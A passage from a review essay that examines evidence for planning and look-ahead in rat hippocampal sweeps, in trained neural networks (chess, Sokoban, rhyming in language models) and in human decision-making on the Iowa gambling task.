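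*Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* (Nakano, Barry and Clopath, 2026) tested the idea in a simulation. A simulated rat ran through a T-maze while an entorhinal signal swept 20 degrees alternately left and right, regardless of the maze's shape. The signal drove simulated place cells, and standard decoding of those cells produced sweeps that appeared to run up the stem and into alternate arms. So entorhinal alternation can, in principle, produce the pattern that researchers had interpreted as planning.

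They then analysed recordings by Vollan's group of 287 hippocampal cells and 681 cells from the entorhinal cortex and parasubiculum in one rat in an M-shaped maze. As the rat approached the fork, its hippocampal activity alternated between the arms, and matching entorhinal activity came roughly 35 milliseconds earlier. The alternation also appeared on return trips, when the correct turn was always the same, and even at most of the outer corners, where the track continued in only one direction.

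This is good evidence that alternation does not require a decision, although it comes from a single animal. The timing fits the view that the hippocampus inherits its sweeps from the entorhinal cortex, but doesn't establish it. The researchers also tested whether the sweeps were unaffected by the maze's shape or followed the track around the bend. If they were unaffected, they would overshoot the arms once the rat was very close to the fork, so cells with fields in the arms should be most active slightly earlier. The 21 cells examined showed such a peak, but it was barely significant.

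Nakano and colleagues propose an F-shaped maze as a better test, with both arms on the same side of the stem. If hippocampal activity still alternated between the arms, a fixed left–right rhythm could not explain the alternation.

### Sweeps that point to a goal

Another experiment has shown that sweeps can do more than alternate around the direction of the head. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, analysed recordings from five rats in the Honeycomb maze, a two-metre field of 61 hexagonal platforms that experimenters can raise and lower separately. The rat waits on one platform for about ten seconds. Two neighbouring platforms then rise, at least one of them closer to an unmarked goal, and the rat steps onto one. Rats often turn on the spot while waiting, so the goal is frequently not in the direction they are facing or moving.

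The 137,651 sweeps that Yu and colleagues identified pointed mainly towards the goal, less strongly in the direction of movement, and only weakly in the direction of the head. If sweeps only alternated around the direction of the head, they should have followed the head as it turned. When the experimenters moved the goal, four rats learned the new location, and their sweeps then favoured it over the old one. The remaining rat kept heading for the original goal, so the researchers left it out of this comparison.

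The two sets of results are compatible. Yu and colleagues built a network model in which sweeps alternate between left and right by default but turn towards a goal if the network receives a signal of the goal's direction. Recordings from four other rats support the idea. These rats returned to a fixed reward on some trials and searched for food at an unpredictable location on others. Their sweeps pointed towards the fixed reward about twice as strongly on the return trips as on the searches. Vollan's foraging rats may have had no particular destination.

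### Replay

When a rat stops moving, its hippocampus can produce longer sequences during brief bursts called sharp-wave ripples. Researchers call these sequences replay because many resemble routes the animal has taken. Replay is similar to offline rehearsal in reinforcement learning, but a sequence of places doesn't show that the animal is updating any stored values.

Replay can also represent new paths. *Wandering tales* describes rats that learned which of 36 locations in an open space contained a reward. Their hippocampal activity represented routes back to it that they had never taken. Yu and colleagues similarly found that the paths represented in 537 replay events from the Honeycomb maze headed towards the goal, although the rats could reach it only through a series of indirect steps. The researchers suggest that theta sweeps strengthen connections between cells with neighbouring fields,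 and that replay later joins these short pieces into longer paths.

A hippocampal sequence may match a future route without containing any knowledge of it. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* describes resting mice whose hippocampal sequences resembled their later activity in environments they had not yet visited. The mice knew nothing about these places, so they could hardly have been simulating their layout. More likely, some sequences already exist in the network, and the brain assigns them to places when the animal gets there.

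### When a neural signal counts as planning

Since planning involves generating and comparing the outcomes of options, a neural signal counts as planning only if it represents the available options, is linked to their evaluation, and altering it changes the choice. For example, a signal that represents both arms of a maze and carries information about their value would not count if it had no effect on where the rat goes.

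Johnson and Redish, and later Kay and colleagues, recorded sweeps down both arms of the maze. These sweeps seem to represent the available options, but a signal that covered everything nearby would also run down both arms. Vollan and colleagues found sweeps into places the rats couldn't enter, and Nakano and colleagues found alternation where there was only one way to go. To meet the condition, the signal should change when the options change and the surrounding space stays the same. Nakano and colleagues report that experiments by Comrie and colleagues (2024) come closer to showing this. The represented alternatives changed with the task's rules and rewards and included distant locations, which would be difficult to explain by short sweeps at fixed angles.

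The Honeycomb results don't meet this condition, at least during the waiting period. The rat doesn't know which two platforms will rise next, so its sweeps cannot represent the results of stepping onto each. They are more like a compass needle that points to the goal. A rat could do well by stepping onto whichever platform was closest to that direction, without representing what would follow from either step.

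The evidence of a link with evaluation is also mixed. In Kay's experiment, the represented arm did not reliably predict the choice, but this doesn't rule out evaluation, because a rat comparing two arms has to represent the worse one as well. There is no evidence, however, that the activity also reflected how good each arm was. Even if the activity had predicted the choice, that would not have shown that it was part of an evaluation. In *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2022) could predict a rat's destination and route from cell activity in the last five seconds before it entered an arena. But the rat may already have decided by then, in which case the activity reflected the result of an evaluation without contributing to it.

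Yu and colleagues provide better evidence, because the sweeps they recorded tracked the reward's location and were related to how well the rats did. They compared 24,200 sweeps before correct choices with 7,938 before mistakes. Rats made more mistakes far from the goal, but after the researchers corrected for distance, the sweeps still clustered more tightly around the goal's direction before correct choices (p = 0.03, one-sided test, five rats). This does not show that the sweeps improved the choices, because a more attentive rat might have had both better-aligned sweeps and better judgement.

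To show that sweeps affect choices, researchers have to alter the sweeps. Removing the hippocampus would disrupt too much else. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* states that rats need both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex to learn a task in which they alternate between the left and right arms of a W-shaped maze. But the task also requires a rat to remember which arm it visited last, so removing the hippocampus could make it fail even if rats never look ahead.

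Nakano and colleagues describe two more precise experiments that interfered with the medial septum, which helps to generate the theta rhythm. Quirk and colleagues found that this impaired performance when the rats were returning from an arm, but not when they were on the centre arm heading to the next choice. Zhang and colleagues also found no effect when the rats were on the centre arm. When they stimulated the septum while rats were in a delay area, ripples became less frequent and the rats made more mistakes.

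These results count against the view that rats need theta sweeps to choose an arm, because the centre arm is where rats seem to compare the options through these sweeps. Enough of the sweeps may have survived the interference for the rats to use them. But if the rats had already chosen before reaching the centre arm, the sweeps there did not determine the choice. The errors after stimulation in the delay area fit the idea that rats use replay to plan, but they fit equally well with the idea that ripples help a rat remember where it has just been.

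A more decisive experiment would change what the sweeps represent instead of disturbing the whole rhythm. For example, experimenters could detect sweeps towards the left arm as they began and interrupt only those. Interrupting left sweeps should bias the rat's choices differently from interrupting right sweeps if the rat uses sweeps to compare the arms, but the side should make no difference if it doesn't. Researchers can make comparable changes inside artificial networks, but none of these rat studies did so. Yu and colleagues leave the causal role of goal-directed sweeps to future experiments.

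So none of these signals has met all three conditions. Rats may still plan, and they may use stereotyped sweeps to do so. As Nakano and colleagues acknowledge, another brain region could compare what the left and right sweeps represent. The sweeps would then provide information for planning, even though their fixed rhythm would continue in an animal with nothing to decide.

### Represented futures and experienced ones

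*Wandering tales* suggests that sequences along untravelled routes might be evidence of mental time travel. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* more cautiously describes such recordings as only hinting at an animal parallel to human imagination. The parallel is worth taking seriously because, in work by Demis Hassabis and colleagues that Burgess describes, people with hippocampal damage had difficulty imagining coherent scenes. The human hippocampus therefore seems to contribute to imagination that people can report. But this does not mean that people experience every sequence their hippocampus produces, let alone that rats do.

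Recordings could provide slightly more evidence about access awareness. In *Skipping ahead*, Robinson and Brandon (2021) review evidence that both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex represent future paths in alternating theta cycles, so information about those paths isn't confined to one region. To show access awareness, an experimenter would also have to find that the rat could use the information for several purposes, not only to turn left or right.

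The sweeps don't show whether the rat experiences anything when it represents the left arm. Yu and colleagues' simulated network also produces sweeps towards a goal, and the researchers can read its represented positions from its simulated cells much as they do with a rat. Few people would conclude that the simulation experiences the goal. The rat may well differ, but the evidence for that would have to come from something other than the sweeps, because the decoder uses only firing rates and spike counts, and its output would be the same whether or not the rat experienced anything.

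## Look-ahead in trained neural networks

Researchers can read every number an artificial neural network computes between input and output, overwrite any of them, and run the same decision again. This lets them test whether changing what the network represents changes its choice, which none of the rat studies did with sweeps.

Networks are also a useful case because they can learn to look ahead through training alone, without anyone programming a search into them. Training only adjusts the strengths of their connections until their outputs improve.

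To find look-ahead, researchers often fit a probe, a simple formula that predicts, for example, a later move from the network's internal activity. Like the decoders for place cells, a probe can't show that the information affects the choice, so researchers also alter the activity and check whether the output changes as predicted. They can replace some of the activity with activity from a different input (patching) or push it in a chosen direction (steering).

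### Absorbing a search and carrying one out

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a network that suggests moves with a search program that explores where they lead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) explain that the network learns to match the results of these searches. If a search explores move *a* N(a) times, the target probability for that move is

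$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)}{\sum_b N(b)}$$

Training reduces −Σ π(a) log p(a), where p(a) is the probability that the network gives to move a, and π(a) is the target, the share of the search's visits spent on that move. If the search spends 600 of its 800 visits on a knight sacrifice, for example, the target for the sacrifice is 0.75. The quantity is smallest when the network's probabilities match the targets.

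After enough training, the network may suggest the sacrifice immediately in similar positions. It could have absorbed the results of past searches and learned to recognise a kind of position in which sacrifices tend to work. Its choice would then be a lookup, like that of a rat that rehearsed between runs. Or it could search at the time of choice, by representing the moves that follow the sacrifice and using them to decide. Strong play is consistent with either. A network might also do both, because imitating a search could teach it to look ahead.

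### Future moves in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela's network without the search program. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker version did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4. A probe given the network's activity before the first move predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained copy.

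The researchers then replaced the activity for one square at a time with activity from a slightly altered board. Replacing it for the third move's square reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the first move's square and the one that differed between the boards, had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

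Another experiment makes it less likely that the network had memorised common sequences, such as a sacrifice followed by a capture and checkmate, and retrieved the third move along with the first. Parts of the network pass information between squares along the routes that particular pieces can take. For example, the researchers stopped the parts for rooks from passing on information from the square where a rook would land on the third move. In 60% of puzzles, this type of change had an effect at least equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18%. The network therefore seems to compute what the piece would do once it got there.

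Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed to require look-ahead, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. The effects were weaker when Black's reply landed on a different square from White's first move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this depends heavily on the position.

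Even when the look-ahead works, it doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues fed the activity of intermediate layers directly into the network's final stage to see which move it would output if it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the correct move but the final output was a different one. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The researchers repeated Jenner's experiments on them and found the usual signs of look-ahead, though altering the activity had somewhat smaller effects.

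In the later layers, the network increasingly favoured safe play, which seems to have overridden the solution. When the researchers steered it away from safe play, it found the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. As with the overtrained mice, failure to choose the better option is weak evidence that the system did not represent it.

### Plans in an agent that had no search to imitate

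Leela's look-ahead may come partly from the searches it was trained on. *An investigation of model-free planning*, by Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), describes an agent that had no searches to copy. It learned to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, without being given a model of the game. It solved considerably more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move, which is hard to explain if it only looked up stored values. Guez and colleagues ask whether a definition of planning should exclude such an agent just because it has no explicit model.

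In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internal activity of an agent of the same design. It played on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes and four targets, and performed three rounds of computation before each action. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether and from which direction the agent would later step onto it, and whether and in which direction it would push a box off it. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes given only the picture of the board did much worse, so the agent had computed information about the routes that was not easy to read off the board.

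The routes decoded from the agent's activity also became more accurate when the researchers made it stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The routes often grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. During training, the agent started to benefit from extra time around when probes could reliably decode the routes.

To find out whether the routes guided the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short one. They changed its activity *g* at square (*x*, *y*) with

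$$g_{x,y} \leftarrow g_{x,y} + w_k$$

where *w*ₖ is the direction that the probe uses to recognise prediction *k*. They added "never" to squares on the short route and a push or step in the right direction at the start of the long one. If the agent used these predictions, it should have taken the long route.

The agent took the long route in 90–99% of trials when the researchers changed its own planned path, depending on which of its three layers they altered. When they changed the planned path of a box, the agent pushed the box the long way in 56%, 73% and 81% of trials, again depending on the layer. Random changes of similar size also produced the long route in roughly 30% of cases, except for boxes in the last layer, where they did so in only 4%. Some of the successes could therefore reflect general disruption. The researchers also renewed the "never" signals at every step, so the agent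 may have been responding to a continuing block as well as to an altered plan. But in the examples they show, the whole decoded route changed, including squares they had not altered.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a mark such as a line break. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, writes a rhyming couplet, it sometimes chooses the rhyme before it reaches the last word of the second line. A model could instead improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at that word.

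To interpret the model's activity, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the model. The substitute is made of units called features, which often correspond to a recognisable word or idea. The researchers tested their interpretation by changing the strength of these features in the original model. One of their examples begins with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it".

At the line break, before the model writes any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" activate features for two rhyming words, "rabbit" and "habit". Without intervention, the model continues, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The rabbit features help produce the rhyme, and they also help produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features at the line break, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead.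 The comparison disappeared along with "rabbit", so the planned word had shaped the words before it.

The researchers could also insert a word that would not have been among the model's candidates. Another poem began, "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and the model's own second line ended in "night". When the researchers inserted a feature for "green" at the line break, the model wrote, "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The line fits a moonlit landscape but doesn't rhyme with "light", so the inserted word evidently took priority over the rhyme that the planning was supposed to produce.

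Across 25 randomly selected poems, the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time. For the carrot couplet, inserting "green" at any other token had no effect on the ending. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They may have missed some features, or the model may often write without choosing a rhyme in advance.

### Rhymes that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

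Outside researchers can't repeat this experiment on Claude, because Anthropic has not released the model's internal workings. The newest studies use models that anyone can download, and their results are mixed.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the rhyme from activity at the line break. The probes worked well in the largest models tested from three families, even though the rhyme came about eight tokens later. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

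The researchers then patched in activity from a first line with a different ending. In one example, the model read a line ending in "fright", but the researchers replaced the activity at that word with activity from the same line ending in "fear". The model continued, "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the percentage of second lines that rhymed with the substituted word when the researchers replaced the activity in all layers at one token.

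| Model | Activity replaced at last word | Activity replaced at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The line break had a clear effect in only one of the 14 models tested, Gemma-3-27B. The large Qwen and Llama models also had information about the rhyme there, but replacing it changed almost nothing. These models seem to have kept using the last word of the first line instead. This is the clearest demonstration in these studies that a network may not use information that a probe can decode.

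Ma and Rui acknowledge that inserting activity at the line break could change the rhyme even if Gemma-3-27B normally ignores activity there. But around the thirtieth of the model's 62 layers, altering activity at the last word stopped changing the rhyme just as altering it at the line break began to. If the model still relied on the last word in later layers, altering it there should have affected the rhyme. The researchers traced most of the transfer to five small components that copy information from one token to another. Each percentage in the table comes from only five pairs of first lines, so the exact figures could change considerably with more.

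Experiments on smaller models give less support to Lindsey's result. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) inserted rhyme features into two models, one with one billion parameters and the other with two billion. Inserting the features at the last token before the rhyme could change the rhyme, but a later correction to the paper reports that inserting them at the line break had no effect.

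Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, draw a more positive conclusion from 23 models. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they calculated the average difference in activity between first lines with one sound and those with the other, then added that difference to the model's activity at a single token. Adding it at the last word changed the rhyme in every model, usually about as reliably as the model rhymed without intervention. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

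The results at the last word only weakly support the claim that implicit planning is universal. Altering the early processing of "fright" to resemble that of "fear" is close to changing the text the model reads. A model that waits until the end of the line to find a rhyme would then rhyme with "fear", and so would a model that chooses the word in advance.

The better evidence comes from the words before the rhyme in the second line. The researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. In all 23 models, the new word had the original rhyme sound more often than expected by chance, so the rest of the second line must have made that sound more likely.

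Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found that Qwen-3 models did little to lead up to a rhyme earlier in the line. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, while without steering they rhymed successfully about 60% of the time. But when the researchers kept steering and asked only for the last word, the models were as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original line as after a line written under steering. If the steered line had been written to lead up to the new rhyme, it should have made that rhyme more likely.

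The two results may be compatible. In the mechanism that Hanna and Ameisen traced, the model writes most of the line without much planning and retrieves the rhyme sound near the end. Occasionally, a feature for a specific word such as "night" is active a little earlier, in time to influence a phrase such as "in the night". Preparing a few words ahead might be enough to satisfy Maar's test even if the model had no target when it started the line.

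### Useful now or useful later

Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and will continue with "is Austin". Hanna and Ameisen point out that a feature for Austin might already be active at "Texas", and that removing it might stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the model could still choose "is" without using that feature. They therefore count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word and affects the words leading up to it.

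In their simplest test, which meets this condition, a model completes a sentence such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The largest model they analysed internally, with 14 billion parameters, gave "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the smallest always chose "a". Removing features for the coming noun made "an" less likely where it was correct. Strengthening those features fivefold made "an" much more likely in the cases the models had got wrong. Neither change had much effect on sentences that required "a", possibly because the models choose "a" by default.

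The feature for "accountant" promotes "an" mainly through intermediate features concerned with choosing the article, since holding all the other features fixed removed most of the effect. This look-ahead spans only a single word. It grew stronger with the size of the model, so we can infer little about much larger models from its weakness in small ones.

### One future or several

Planning also requires comparing options, and Jenner and colleagues say they did not test whether Leela compares different lines of play. Cruz reports evidence that it considers several lines, which makes a comparison more plausible. But the network could consider several lines without comparing them, if it didn't use the value of the position each one ends in.

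Claude's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time, so the model represented two possible endings. But the more active feature might determine the ending without the model generating either line or assessing how good it would be. The result of inserting "green" also suggests that the model does not reliably check whether the planned word rhymes.

The Sokoban agent comes closest to meeting the three conditions for a neural signal to count as planning, though the case is good but incomplete. The agent represents routes, and altering these representations changes what it does. In some levels, the decoded plan first sends a box along an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, then switches to a longer one. In others, the agent changes which box it plans to push to which target. These changes suggest that the agent evaluates a route and rejects it, but Bush and colleagues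 base this interpretation on examples, and they did not separately identify and alter a signal for how good a route was. An agent could also produce such changes by correcting local faults in a single route until it worked, without comparing two complete routes.

These interventions establish mechanisms but, like the recordings from rats, do not show whether awareness is involved. A language model's reports about itself are not straightforward evidence either. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. Internally, it had estimated the total while separately working out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. This explanation did not match the computation the researchers had found. A model's claim that it did or did not plan a rhyme could be wrong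 in the same way.

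## Human choices guided by consequences that people cannot report

People can misdescribe their own choices, much as Claude misdescribed its arithmetic. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, participants chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right but said they had chosen it for its quality. When asked whether its position had influenced them, they denied it.

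Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, doubt that this shows an unconscious influence. The participants mostly examined the stockings from left to right. If they followed the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last one, prefer this pair", they would always end up preferring the final pair, because the stockings were identical. Position would then matter only because it set the order of comparison. Participants would be right to say that they had judged quality, even though they were wrong to think that one pair was better. To show an unconscious influence, the researchers would have had to ask about the comparisons and find that participants denied making them.

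Newell and Shanks distinguish several points at which an unconscious influence could enter a decision. A doctor, for example, may not notice a symptom that sways her, or may notice it without realising that it predicts an illness. She may know that it does but misjudge how much weight she gives it. She may miss the feedback on whether her diagnosis was right, or not realise that she is making a judgement at all. A doctor who misjudges her own weighting may still be fully aware of what each treatment would lead to, so the misjudgement does not show that she is unaware of the consequences.

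### Measuring awareness

Subjective measures of awareness rely on what people say about their experience or knowledge, such as whether they saw a symbol or how confident they are. Objective measures test how accurately people answer when they have to respond. For example, researchers may flash one of two symbols, ask which it was, and count anyone who does no better than guessing as unaware.

Subjective measures can miss awareness because people have to decide how much evidence justifies a "yes". Phillips (2021), in *Scepticism about Unconscious Perception is the Default Hypothesis*, stresses this problem. Psychologists deal with it by separating a person's sensitivity from their caution:

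$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the proportion of trials with a symbol on which the person says "yes", F is the same proportion for trials without one, and z converts each proportion into a position on the normal curve. One viewer says "yes" on 69% of trials with a symbol and 31% of those without. Another says "yes" on 16% and 2.3%, respectively. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they detect the symbol equally well. But the second viewer denies seeing the symbol on 84% of the trials that contain it, and a researcher who accepted these denials would find a great deal of "unconscious" perception.

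Objective measures have the opposite weakness. If someone's forced guesses are better than chance, the symbol has affected her answers, but this doesn't show whether it did so consciously. A very strict objective test could count every influence as awareness.

Researchers can be misled even by a good test if they use it afterwards to pick out "unaware" people. Suppose that everyone in a study can identify the symbol 60% of the time and takes a test of 20 trials. By luck alone, about 24% of them will get ten or fewer right, which looks like guessing. If the researchers then analyse only this group's choices, they may find that the symbols influenced people who apparently couldn't see them. Yet on a second test, the same people would average 60%. Selecting individual trials causes a similar problem, because people will have seen a little on some of the trials where they report seeing nothing.

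Newell and Shanks therefore set four criteria for a measure of awareness. It should be unaffected by things that don't influence the choice, such as a wish to please the experimenter. It should cover the information the choice actually depended on. Researchers should use it during the choice or as soon as possible afterwards, and give people the same cues they had when choosing. A vague question fails the last criterion, since people often leave out things they would have mentioned if asked directly.

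### Four decks of cards

The most influential evidence that people act on consequences before they can report them comes from the Iowa gambling task. A player draws cards one at a time from any of four decks, usually 100 cards in total, without knowing when the game will end. Every card pays some money, but some cards also carry a loss. The first ten cards of each deck have the following outcomes, in dollars.

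| | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on every card | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Losses | 150, 200, 250, 300 and 350 | 1,250 once | 50 five times | 250 once |
| Result of ten cards | −250 | −250 | +250 | +250 |

The bad decks look better at first. Deck B's loss comes on its ninth card, so a player who takes eight cards from it is $800 ahead and has no reason yet to leave. Most players gradually move towards C and D.

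In a famous experiment, reported in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), Antoine Bechara and colleagues at the University of Iowa measured players' skin conductance, which rises when people sweat slightly. They stopped the game at intervals to ask how players felt and to request, "Tell me all that you know about what is going on in this game." By about card 50, on average, players had a hunch that some decks were riskier, and by about card 80 they could explain why. But between about cards 10 and 50, their skin conductance was reportedly already higher before they took a card from a bad deck, and their choices were improving. About 30% never managed to explain the decks but still chose well.

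People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, showed no such bodily response and kept taking cards from the bad decks. Some did so even after they could say which decks were bad.

Bechara's group explained these results with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that past losses leave an emotional response that returns when a person considers the same option and steers them away from it. If this is right, people can avoid a bad deck because of the losses it would bring, even before they can say that it would bring any.

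The evidence for the timing was weaker than its fame suggests. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (Fernie and Tunney, 2013) reports that the 1997 difference in skin conductance before choices from good and bad decks was never statistically significant. The patients may also have failed because they were bad at reversing what they had learned. Decks A and B are the most profitable at first, so players have to give up an early preference, and people who struggle to do that would do poorly even if bodily signals played no part.

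### Asking players more precise questions

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, repeated the game with 40 people. Half answered the original open questions, and the other half answered more detailed ones. The second group rated each deck from −10 to +10 and estimated its average result, the size of its wins and losses, and how often it lost. They also said which deck they would pick if they could use only one for the rest of the game.

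*Emotion-based learning* (Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) reports that, when asked these questions, players could say after 20 cards whether decks seemed good or bad, and most could correctly name good decks by card 50. Players who chose well usually had enough knowledge to guide their choices. Maia and McClelland concluded that unconscious signals were not needed to explain the players' behaviour.

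Among the half of the players who were asked open questions, the measured onset of a hunch depends on the scoring rule. If a player counts as having a hunch from the first time she expresses one, 88% reached this stage, at card 43 on average. If she counts only once she expresses a hunch and never falls back to a lower level of knowledge, 62.5% reached it, at card 62 on average. This 19-card difference is large enough to change the conclusion about whether knowledge comes before or after the bodily signals.

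Replying in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) pointed out that the new study had included no patients and had not measured skin conductance. They also held that emotion could guide choices with or without conscious knowledge. This fairly defends the hypothesis that emotion matters, but it gives up the part that would have shown that consequences can guide choices outside awareness. Maia and McClelland answered that they had never claimed to refute somatic markers, only to show that the game could be explained more simply.

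### Whether knowledge or the bodily signal comes first

Fernie and Tunney measured knowledge and skin conductance in the same 32 participants, mostly postgraduate students, who played for real money. Before each card, participants considered their choice for at least five seconds while the researchers measured the anticipatory response. Half the participants answered the open questions and half the detailed ones, after the first 20 cards and then after every ten.

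All but one of the players who got the open questions had a hunch, at card 43 on average. In the other half, 80% consistently rated one of the best decks highest, starting at card 39 on average. Players took significantly more cards from the good decks than from the bad ones only after they showed such knowledge. The five players who never showed it did not learn to choose well.

The anticipatory skin responses did not differ significantly between decks, either before or after players showed knowledge. If a bodily warning had produced the improvement, the responses should have differed before players showed knowledge. A null result from 32 people cannot rule out a small difference, and Fernie and Tunney acknowledge that skin conductance is a crude measure and that other studies have found the difference. Their players did react more strongly to losses from the bad decks before they showed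 knowledge than afterwards. These reactions followed the losses, so they were not anticipatory, though they could be how an emotional marker forms.

The order of events still doesn't show that knowledge caused the better choices. A player who rates deck B at −4 may be basing the rating on how she feels about the deck, and she may use the same feeling to choose. Her ratings and choices would then improve together without one causing the other. Turnbull and colleagues similarly think that players become aware early of how good the decks are, but that this awareness is a gut feeling.

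Players' answers about money support this interpretation. Nearly all of Fernie and Tunney's participants could tell that C and D were better than A and B, but many thought that the bad decks made money overall or that the good ones lost it. Deck A was the only deck for which the average payoff calculated from each player's estimates matched what the player had actually received. So the players had access to something like a cached value but had a poor idea of the outcomes behind it.

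Fernie and Tunney also describe an experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues that makes it harder to attribute the improvement to knowledge. After each choice, players bet on whether it would pay off, on the assumption that people bet high when they know they have chosen well. Players who answered detailed questions began to bet well earlier than those who answered open ones. They did not begin to choose well any earlier, as they should have if awareness guided their choices. This is good evidence that awareness can improve without choices improving, provided that betting measures awareness. Betting may partly measure willingness to take risks, since detailed questions could make people less nervous about betting without telling them anything new.

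Stress affects both people's choices and their awareness of which decks are good. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Under Stress*, had 76 students play 140 cards each and told some of them that they would have to give a speech afterwards. The unstressed students took on average 58 more cards from the good decks than from the bad ones, while the stressed students took about three more from the bad decks than from the good ones. The unstressed students also rated the decks more accurately from the second block of 20 cards onwards. But stress also worsened performance on a separate test of reflective thinking, so poorer awareness may have accompanied the bad choices without causing them.

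### The popularity of deck B

Researchers usually add together the cards chosen from the two good decks, which can hide what players are responding to. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) analyzed each deck separately in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*. The table gives the average number of cards chosen from each deck, out of 100.

| Questions asked | Deck A | Deck B | Deck C | Deck D |
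|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 14.40 | 27.00 | 30.65 | 27.95 |
| Detailed | 14.50 | 21.95 | 30.95 | 32.60 |

Players took far more cards from deck B than from deck A, although both decks lose the same amount in the long run. Players who were sensitive to long-run results should have avoided both equally. Deck B pays out without a loss nine times in ten, and Chiu and colleagues conclude that players respond to how often they win or lose and are short-sighted about the total. They cite a review in which 58 of 86 studies showed a similar preference for deck B.

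This goes a little too far, because players in both groups took about 60% of their cards from the good decks, and those who answered detailed questions took significantly fewer from B than from D, although both decks have only one loss in every ten cards. The total therefore seems to have some influence, and Chiu and colleagues allow that it may be a secondary factor. But their reanalysis weakens the task as a test of foresight. A player who avoids deck A because she often loses money on it is sensitive to a consequence, though not the one the researchers had in mind. As Chiu and colleagues say, their results don't settle whether emotion or knowledge guides players.

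Chiu and colleagues also suspect that the detailed questions changed how people played by drawing attention to deck B's large loss. The evidence for this is weak, because the two groups didn't differ significantly on any deck. Frequent questioning could still have this effect, since someone who has to estimate a deck's losses every ten cards may start keeping track of them.

### Implicit prospection

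Seligman and colleagues think that most prospection is implicit. Gerrans and Sander (2013), in *Feeling the future*, try to explain how this could work. In their account, someone who imagines the smell and lurching deck of a ferry and decides to fly instead is using explicit prospection. They argue that people can also use implicit representations of past experience to get a feeling about a future option without picturing it. Young children and some animals might do the same, and it could be a precursor to imagining one's own future.

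Gerrans and Sander's main example is an imagined patient with prosopagnosia, who can see faces and their features but can't tell whether a face is familiar, even when it belongs to a relative. Some real patients still recognise faces covertly. Their skin conductance rises when they see someone they know, and the familiar face affects how they respond in other tasks. In the example, the patient has to choose companions for a dinner next week from a set of photographs. Gerrans and Sander expect she would prefer friends to strangers and enemies, without being able to explain why. She would be using implicit information from the past to anticipate how enjoyable the dinner would be, and they think this counts as implicit prospection.

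One could reply that she only needs a conditioned preference. She has enjoyed a friend's company many times, so his face now produces a pleasant feeling, and she points to the photograph that produces the most pleasant one. Nothing in this process represents a dinner, and it would work just as well if the experimenter had asked which photograph she would like to keep.

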